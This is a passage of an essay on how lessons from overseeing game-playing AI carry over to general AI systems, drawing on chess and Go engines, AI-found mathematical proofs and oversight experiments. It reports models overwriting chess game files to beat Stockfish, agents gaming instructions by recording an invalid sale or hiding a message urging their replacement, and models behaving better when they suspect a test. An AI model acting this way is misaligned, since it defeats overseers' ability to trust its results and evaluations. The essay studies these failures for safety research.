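$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

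The estimate needs the most playouts when $p=0.5$, about 96 to come within ten percentage points and about 9,600 to come within one. The copies need some randomness in their choices, or they would repeat the same game. The estimate also applies only to the players that produced it. If both copies share a blind spot, as two copies of the 2022 KataGo would with a threatened ring, more playouts won't reveal it.

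An overseer who follows a system's advice on a company merger sees only one result. Suppose the overseer thinks the system is equally likely to be a good adviser, whose mergers succeed 70 percent of the time, or a bad one, whose mergers succeed 40 percent of the time. If the merger fails, the probability that the adviser is good drops from 50 to 33 percent, which leaves the overseer unsure which kind it is. Over 96 comparable mergers, the good adviser would have about 67 successes and the bad one about 38, enough to tell them apart, but few companies will ever make that many.

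AlphaZero's own training relied on the same advantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an undated essay from the time of GPT-3. They note that a program can try a move, see what follows and return to the same position, which nobody can do in the real world. They add that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 percent risk per step, 60 percent of attempts survive ten steps and 0.6 percent survive a hundred.

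They conclude that developers will train powerful systems mostly on short tasks that someone can grade. This prediction has been fairly accurate, since developers have put much of their reinforcement learning into mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It also implies that the settings overseers face differ from games by degree. Engineers can test a bridge design for stability before anyone builds it, so overseeing an AI engineer is more like overseeing AlphaZero than overseeing an AI that sets a company's strategy for the next decade.

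### A goal that everyone knows

When AlphaGo played move 37, spectators wondered whether it was a mistake, but not whether AlphaGo was trying to lose. Even Shin Jin-seo, who badly misread KataGo's third move in their 2026 handicap match, never had to doubt that it was playing to win. An odd recommendation from a general system could also mean that the system is pursuing something other than what its overseer wants.

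The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can define an objective completely on a simulated chessboard but have very little chance of doing so in the real world. A medical system, for instance, would have to weigh the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and hospitals, which nobody fully knows beforehand. Russell's example of a badly chosen objective is maximising clicks, the usual goal of software that selects social media posts. The software can achieve this by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

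Not knowing an agent's goal also weakens the popular argument that a weak player can predict a chess engine's win without predicting its moves. That prediction relies on knowing that the engine plays to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal could infer it if the results of its past actions share something simple. A handful of chess games would be enough to infer the engine's goal, since very different moves keep ending in checkmate.

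It is much harder to infer the goal of an assistant that has pleased its users for a year. Its record fits both the goal of helping them and the goal of pleasing them, since the two lead to different behavior only when users misjudge what helps them. So a long record of good results, which is strong evidence of a chess engine's goal, is weaker evidence of a general system's.

Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. In his mathematical models, such a machine never has a reason to resist being switched off. We can't judge from AlphaZero whether this would work, because AlphaZero has no human preferences to learn.

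### Rules that limit what the agent can do

AlphaZero's policy head has outputs only for moves on the board. In an Arbital article, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He also warns that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world.

*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2025 in which agents could act outside the game. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to beat Stockfish with the black pieces. The models entered their moves through a shell, a text interface that can also run other commands on the computer. Some of them used the shell to get moves from Stockfish itself or to overwrite the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this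 without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when the researchers prompted them.

These models are old now, and Morris doesn't give the rates at which they tampered. They also had practically no chance of beating Stockfish fairly, so the experiment tests what a system does when it can't carry out an instruction by the intended means. It provides little evidence about how often models cheat at tasks they can do. Still, a grandmaster overseeing the game would have needed to check the files rather than study the board, because a very strong grasp of chess doesn't help an overseer notice that a model has edited a file.

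This behaviour also occurs outside chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that the user replace it. Every frontier model in the study exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Letting models give up on a task, or telling them not to use a particular exploit, lowered the rate substantially but not to zero.

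They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of such behaviour by 32 to 170 percent. AlphaZero also learned by reinforcement learning, but this did no harm of that kind because a win under the rules of chess was exactly what its developers wanted. The closest equivalent in Go was the pass attack on KataGo, which exploited a scoring rule that human players don't use. But the adversary made only legal moves, and the people reviewing its games could see all of them.

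An overseer can restore some of the protection that rules provide by restricting a system's actions. If Palisade's models had been able to submit only legal moves, none of them could have changed a file. But a system confined this tightly is useful for little besides chess, and people want general systems partly for what they can do outside any fixed list of actions.

### An agent with nothing to gain from misleading anyone

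When a probe fails to find king safety in AlphaZero's network, researchers look for a technical cause, such as too large a penalty on the probe's weights. They don't have to consider whether the network behaves differently when someone is studying it, because AlphaZero's training rewards only predictions about the game, not misleading researchers.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical look at research on AI deception, suggests that to mislead people strategically about its abilities, a model might need to know that it is an AI system, that people may be evaluating it, and that its outputs affect its later training. This knowledge is called situational awareness. AlphaZero has none of it, but the outputs of some language models already include suspicions that they are being tested.

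*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect models to become more situationally aware. Models trained on internet text can describe at length how developers build and use neural networks, and applying that information to themselves would earn more reward on many training tasks. *Scheming AIs* (2023) also considers situational awareness a fairly strong default unless developers work to prevent it, but says that many useful tasks may not require it and that developers should explore how far they can do without it. If they succeeded, general systems would be more like game agents in this respect, and the evidence from games would apply to them better.

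Game agents can learn about people, though, when that helps them win. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela to play with a handicap, starting without one or more pieces. The ordinary program plays as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it plays badly from a position that is lost against best play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the team instead trained a network on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. Playing without one of its knights in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the network won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

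This network has no information about an overseer, and its opponents all know that it is playing to win. But it has learned which positions people mishandle through ordinary training on wins and losses. A deceptive oracle of the kind Miller and colleagues imagined would need much the same knowledge. I take this as a sign that the earlier experiments showed no deception because of what developers rewarded, not because of a natural limit on game agents.

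### Concepts and explanations learned from people

Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters through puzzles because people and AlphaZero have no common language. A language model learned from human text, so it should share more concepts with its overseer and can at least try to describe the rest. To this extent, games make overseeing a language model look harder than it is.

Even AlphaZero may be less alien than its reputation suggests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that, for most of its moves, experts can list the considerations that make the move a leading candidate. It predicts that more general systems will be familiar in the same way. If asked to design a fusion power plant, for example, such a system would start from known ways of confining plasma, then simulate and experiment as people do, but more efficiently.

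That is a weaker kind of understanding than overseers usually need, as the essay acknowledges. An expert who can list the points in favour of a move may have no idea why AlphaZero preferred it to the next best one. Lee Sedol's estimate that a top Go player understands about three in ten AI moves is much less optimistic, though it concerns a different game.

Learning from human text doesn't make a network's workings understandable either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that when training ends, Claude's developers don't understand its strategies for solving problems. As with the proposed chess tutor, Claude's fluent account of its own reasoning may be persuasive without being accurate.

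*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) gives some idea of what false explanations look like. People and language models tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. False statements occurred in 51 percent of the conversations with language models and 49 percent of those with human persuaders. Technically true but misleading statements occurred in 37 and 25 percent, respectively. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones.

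This is mildly encouraging, because an overseer who can check individual statements would usually find a false one when an argument is misleading. It's less encouraging for an overseer who judges an argument by its style. Persuaders who were arguing for the truth used more mathematics and appealed more often to general principles, but language models did both more than people did, whichever side they argued. An overseer who has learned from human arguments to trust a calculation might therefore trust a language model too much.

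Kim and colleagues think long conversations give the overseer an advantage. A model that is hiding something has to keep its story consistent, and every answer is another chance to contradict itself. But a more capable model should also be better at staying consistent, so this check could become less useful as overseers come to need it more. Researchers can't test this on AlphaZero, because it makes no statements that could contradict each other.

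### A visible board and a small vocabulary

A chess position consists of 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, and a few facts about earlier moves. The overseer can see all of it. When AlphaZero evaluates a position more accurately than a grandmaster, it has made better use of the same information. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the camera could show a diamond that was no longer there, and an overseer with unlimited time to think would still be wrong.

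The small vocabulary matters most for probes. McGrath and colleagues could label 100,000 positions by computer because a program can decide whether a fork is on the board. An overseer of a language model would want a probe for misleading statements, but people disagree about which statements are misleading. In the persuasion study, this category had the lowest agreement among both human and AI judges, at 0.36 and 0.44 on two scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe for misleading statements would therefore be trained on less reliable labels than the chess probes were.

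It is less clear whether a more complex and uncertain world gives the smarter party a bigger advantage. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that it doesn't, because as strategy games get more complex, small errors multiply, predictions fail sooner, and numerical advantage and starting position matter more. In an untested thought experiment, the essay suggests that a 30-second head start in the game StarCraft would probably let a great human player consistently beat a superintelligence.

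Barak and Edelman reach a similar view through forecasting. The best weather models predict the next few days far better than simple ones do, but their advantage fades further out, where a historical average does about as well. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which the future heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that the heads of companies would score much higher if processing information quickly were the key to long-term strategy. This seems to me weak evidence about AI, because it compares people within a narrow range and company boards select for many other things.

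A reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues instead that the stronger party's advantage should keep growing as one moves from simple games to complex ones and then to the real world. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw with a perfect tic-tac-toe player, but nobody can draw with the best chess programs. Go has many more possible positions than chess and seems to baffle people even more.

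Both sides could be right, since these three games offer progressively more options without getting noisier. More options give a clever agent more to find, while noise limits how far ahead it can plan. But noise also makes oversight harder, because when good plans often fail by chance, the overseer can't tell from the result whether a plan was good.

### Handicaps and tools

Writers on AI often disagree about whether humanity would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI the way a weak player loses to a chess engine. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested the comparison by playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces missing. titotal has an estimated rating of about 1100, which implies a one in 1.3 million chance of winning on equal terms. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. titotal avoided wild tactics and exchanged pieces at every opportunity, until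 the extra queen decided the game.

When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. Stockfish had no training for such games. The Leela networks trained for them are far more dangerous opponents, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them online, has documented. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games at slow time limits, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers an open blitz challenge with a $300 prize. In the table, a draw counts as half a point.

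| Engine and handicap | Human opponents | Time for each person | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish without a queen | titotal, rated about 1100 | Not stated | 10% |
| Stockfish without a rook | titotal | Not stated | About 97% |
| Leela without a rook | 17 players, average about 2170 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 71% |
| Leela without a rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 75% |
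| Leela without a queen, opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, the challenge's only winner | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | 41% |

These results exceed some confident predictions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing a queen would cut AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, so that any grandmaster should easily beat it. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, only drew a match against Leela at queen odds. The match was played at bullet speed, which favours the engine because players have very little time to think, but the result still suggests that people are poor at guessing how large an advantage is safe against an opponent trained to overcome it.

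Time to think is an advantage. Kaufman estimates that the people in Jerusalem gained about 600 rating points against Leela by playing slowly instead of at blitz speed. Even so, nobody who scored below 97 percent on the website's measure of accuracy won a game with the extra rook. An overseer with large advantages over a system, such as the power to restrict its access or switch it off, might likewise lose them through a few small, hurried errors.

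The odds games probably exaggerate the danger in one respect. Games can be repeated, which helps overseers but also helped Leela learn to beat people. Its networks practised against imitations of people and lost nothing by failing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a discussion of similar games, quotes a list of disadvantages a confined AI system would face, including having little practice and being worse off if caught trying.

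According to that essay, chess with a handicap settles little about oversight, and I agree. Its main doubt about confining AI systems and using them for safety research is that it takes people a great deal of work to tell good research from research the systems were trained to make look good. It gives less weight to the risk of escape. An extra queen helps a person win at chess, but it doesn't help an overseer judge whether research is sound.

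Barak and Edelman object to the comparison with chess. Chess players are forbidden to consult an engine, but people facing a powerful AI would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. The real contest would be between an AI with long-term plans and people assisted by AI systems that do short, checkable tasks. This is a fair criticism of anyone who pictures an overseer working alone. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight aim to provide roughly this kind of assistance.

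The record of such teams in chess is less reassuring. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that people working with engines used to beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. That hardly matters in chess, because everyone wants the same thing from an engine, which is to win. But an overseer who can only pass on what their AI tools conclude still needs some reason to trust those tools, even though the tools make the team stronger.

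| Difference | How games mislead | Oversight method most affected |
|---|---|---|
| People can replay a position and count the results | Too optimistic | Training and checking a system by its results |
| Everyone knows the agent's goal | Too optimistic | Relying on a system's past record |
| The rules limit the agent's actions | Too optimistic | Adversarial testing, which has to anticipate actions outside the task |
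| The agent gains nothing by misleading its overseer | Too optimistic | Eliciting latent knowledge |
| The agent learned without human concepts or language | Too pessimistic about shared concepts, too optimistic about false explanations | Learning from a system's explanations |
| Everyone can see the whole board, and its vocabulary is small | Too optimistic | Probing, which needs concepts that people can label reliably |

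## Observations of general AI systems

Mathematics resembles a board game more than any other work that general AI systems now do. Its rules are fixed, and a computer can check a finished proof mechanically, much as it can score a finished game of Go. But the language models that write the proofs learned from human mathematics. If learning from people were enough to keep a system's reasoning familiar, mathematicians should be able to read these proofs about as easily as one another's.

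### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point $(x,y,z)$ into another point. The conjecture was that if such a map is locally reversible, meaning that points very near each other always go to different places, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial map is locally reversible exactly when its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a non-zero constant. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), the question had been open since 1939.

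On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, yet it sends all three points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, the last component is $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle by 20 July, and others did the same in Lean, another proof checker.

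So people knew almost at once that the conjecture was false, but not why this map worked. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle". For a degree-seven map in three variables, up to 1,329 nonconstant coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives these figures as 1,299 and 120, the second being for a single polynomial, but the conclusion is the same.) A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

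Tao rebuilt the counterexample from polynomial multiplication, which is much more familiar. Multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic $Q$ gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be $L$, so three different pairs give the same cubic and multiplication is irreversible overall. Tao then requires that $L$ and $Q$ share no root. This prevents a small change to the pair from swapping a root of $L$ with a root of $Q$, so nearby pairs always have different products. Under this condition, multiplication is reversible close up but not overall, as a counterexample has to be.

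The inputs to this map still have to form ordinary three-dimensional space. Each pair has five coefficients. Tao's condition and a further restriction on the cubic reduce the five dimensions to three, but the resulting set is defined by two complicated equations. The restriction can be of essentially three kinds, and only one makes the set ordinary space in different coordinates. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) offered one the following month.

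| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Alpöge announces the map |
| 20 July | Proof checkers confirm it, and Gallagher constructs infinitely many more |
| 21 July | Tao rebuilds it from polynomial multiplication |
| 23 July | Speyer explains it through the tangent lines of a curve |
| 30 July | Gao extends Speyer's idea to higher dimensions |
| 12 September | Van den Essen derives it with elementary algebra |

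Speyer's explanation is the easiest to picture. A point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines, and for some other curves a typical point lies on three or more. So a map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to the point at that position sends several inputs to the same point. The rest of the construction adjusts this map until its determinant is constant. Gao calls the mechanism strikingly classical.

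The counterexample combines shared concepts in a new way, like much of what Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. It also does well on their transfer test, because Gao used the idea to build new examples in four and five dimensions. But AI systems helped people understand it. Fable assisted Gao with the proofs, and Tao used a chatbot to confirm calculations. The speed of progress in those weeks is therefore weak evidence of how fast people would understand such a result without AI, although overseers could use the same help.

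*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) comes closest to showing that a person could have found the map. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, makes the simplest available choice at each step and arrives at essentially Alpöge's map after a few pages of algebra. But the derivation starts from knowing that the last component of the finished counterexample factorises. Van den Essen had at first assumed that extending a polynomial of this kind to a counterexample was too much to hope for. The note shows that a short route existed, but does not establish how Fable found the map.

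### Proofs that nobody had read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that even a poor approximate solution to a problem with many constraints can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody yet understood the proof or almost any of the other manuscripts.

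Aaronson quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area typically encode a possible solution with a lot of redundancy, so that a few random checks will expose a false one. The code used here was neither of the two standard ones Moshkovitz named, and she called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's Astra to combine claims from across the text to work out what the central construction guarantees. She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist.

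Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics, who found novel ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but thought it needlessly hard to read. An overseer can't easily tell a strange idea from a familiar one that is badly explained, since both are hard to understand at first.

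In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) tried to separate new devices from known ones in the arguments for 38 of the 372 problems. An AI system read each argument, picked out up to about three devices and searched the literature for precedents. The code in the Unique Games proof counted as new, though the proof then applies an existing theorem to it unchanged. The most common pattern across the 38 was an established method in a new setting, and Xie found no new foundational theory. These grades are provisional, because "new" means only that the search found nothing similar. Xie also reports extending one of the extracted lemmas from circuits with three layers to circuits with any fixed number of layers, which is better evidence than a novelty grade that somebody can use the lemma.

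In two other cases, people with more time were able to clarify proofs that AI had found or helped find. The Komlós conjecture is that, for any list of vectors of length at most 1, one can give each a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant. An AI research agent found the first proof, which was technical and used advanced techniques. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), most of these techniques were unnecessary unless one needed the best constant, and Karingula and Lovett later found an elementary proof. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro helped solve a problem of Paul Erdős in April. Two mathematicians rewrote the argument to make it readable, and in May a group of eight used its key idea in a cleaner proof of a related conjecture.

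These cases count against a strong version of the incompressibility argument, since the first proof was much harder to follow than it had to be. They don't show how often this happens, because mathematicians write expositions of the proofs they manage to simplify, and no such paper would exist for a proof that nobody could simplify.

The largest proof so far may test this. In November, Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 12 working years to finish. For now the proof resembles an endgame tablebase, because anyone can inspect each step but the whole is far too long to follow. Unlike a tablebase, it may contain ideas that people can extract.

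### What a proof checker leaves to people

A game's rules define winning for both the program and its overseer, but in mathematics someone has to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that no computer can establish this automatically, so human experts have to read the Lean code. He also said that some of the formal versions in the October release appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself. Checking the statement is much less work than reading a proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

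About 42 percent of the papers had formal versions when Quanta Magazine wrote about them on 9 October. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived.

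In another case from the same notes, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and OpenAI's Codex had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it again. The AI reviewers seem to have shared a blind spot with GPT-6 Pro, just as two copies of KataGo would both overlook a threatened ring. OSVerify also runs on frontier models in these tests, so a better procedure may find mistakes that a similar model misses when simply asked for a review.

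### Comparing proofs of the same theorems

Open problems are a poor basis for comparing styles, because there is usually no human proof to set beside the machine's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite only Euclid's definitions, his axioms and earlier propositions. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of results that two proofs cite, their similarity is

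$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one proof cites five results and another cites nine, with four in common, they cite ten distinct results and their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Euclid's. About 40 percent of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's, a pattern Li and colleagues call building from the ground up.

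Much of the gap reflects how explicit the proofs are. About 68 percent of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's reasoning but cited it in more or less detail than he did, and 27 percent took a different route. Different routes were more common when Euclid's own proof was longer, rising from 10 percent for the shortest proofs to 69 percent for the longest. Newer models did not take different routes steadily more often. Claude Fable 5.1 took one for 7 percent of the propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 35 percent.

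The study is less informative about whether AI proofs are alien. The 0.68 figure comes from comparing a model with itself, and two human authors might also differ a lot from Euclid and from each other. The comparison across models suggests the same conclusion, but it also lacks a second human author.

### When nobody can check the answer

No proof checker can verify the answers to a lawyer's or surgeon's questions. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, studied how people judge a model's answers to such questions. It began with data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. That result had seemed to show that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

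In the factual part of the data, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong, on average 4.5 against 5.6. They did best when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers, and the model is right with probability $m$ on any question, this strategy scores

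$$k+(1-k)m$$

which beats the model alone by $k(1-m)$. Someone who knows 40 percent of the answers and has a model that is right 70 percent of the time would score 82 percent. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the gain shrinks to two points. It is zero when the person knows none of the answers, which is the case that scalable oversight is for. The evidence for this strategy is indirect, since hard questions could also have caused both the longer conversations and the wrong answers.

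The main experiment used 106 freelancers and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, now a very old model, and knew that it was usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate. This group scored 73 percent and the others 74 percent. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research would have scored 75 percent.

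The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many participants took the absence of a contradiction as support. The suggestions didn't help much, perhaps because experts thought only 39 percent of those for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, so their results don't show that debate would fail. But they say they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who just read a frontier model's chosen answer.

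Deferring to an AI system can be sensible for anyone who only wants to be right. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), Kontorovich recalls that once chess computers were strong enough, human-computer teams tended to lose when the human overrode the computer. In reply to a similar point about mathematics, Koberda says that people must still understand enough to evaluate what machines produce. A person who always defers is as accurate as the system but provides no protection against its errors.

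Developers hope to hand some of this judging to AI systems, including in safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs where they felt strongly about the choice. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another experienced researcher. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for Fable runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so it may have done little better than chance.

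Fable's low score is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than which proposal would have worked. A system with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. AlphaGo's move 37 would have failed a test of agreement with Go professionals, and only the rest of the game could show that it was sound. Proposals in safety research rarely get such a clear result, and running both proposals to compare them takes a lot of resources.

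AI agents already do research well when they have a score to aim at. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, so the methods did more than raise one score. The agents' situation looks much like AlphaZero's, with the benchmark in place of the rules, but there is no such benchmark for choosing between research proposals.

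### Whether readable neurons mean familiar concepts

If people can't check a system's answers, they might still be able to inspect its concepts. That would be easiest if each neuron mainly represented one concept, because an overseer could then look for a concept without first training a probe.

A neuron can respond to a single concept that people don't recognize. Olah expected the concepts of superhuman systems to stay crisp as they became more alien, and a crisp alien concept could have its own neuron. To show that a neuron's concept is familiar, someone would have to describe it in words and use the description to predict when the neuron is active in new cases. Many of the named features in Leela's BT4 network had descriptions too loose to pass this test.

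People can also understand parts of a system without understanding the whole. BT4 had a readable feature for White's pawn on g2, but researchers could trace only a little of how that feature steered the network away from a checkmate. Similarly, a Lean expert can read any single line of the Riemann proof without necessarily understanding the whole proof. Readable neurons would most help an overseer check whether a system is representing something at all, such as the possibility that a user is lying. They would help less in explaining why it preferred one of two sensible plans, because that depends on how thousands of neurons combine.

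### Models that suspect a test

Overseers would particularly like to find the model's concept of its own situation. Some language models already write, during a task, that someone may be testing them.

A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use, something no board-game agent does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of evaluations, it will misbehave in 0.5 percent of them. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of ordinary use, it will misbehave in 8 percent of that use, which is 16 times the rate found in evaluations.

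A model's written suspicion doesn't establish that anything like this happens. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and may act the same way whether or not it does. To find out, researchers need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use, and whether its behaviour changes when they remove the suspicion, for instance by steering its activations. But steering can change more than the intended concept, as the chess experiments showed.

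For now, the suspicion is at least visible when a model writes it down. If developers trained a model to stop writing such remarks, they might remove the evidence without removing the suspicion.

Adversarial testing is affected most when an AI system can recognize that it is being tested. The program that learned to beat KataGo could try thousands of bizarre games, and their strangeness never made KataGo play more cautiously. For a general system, a contrived situation is a clue that someone is testing it, so more elaborate tests may reveal less about how it behaves in ordinary use.
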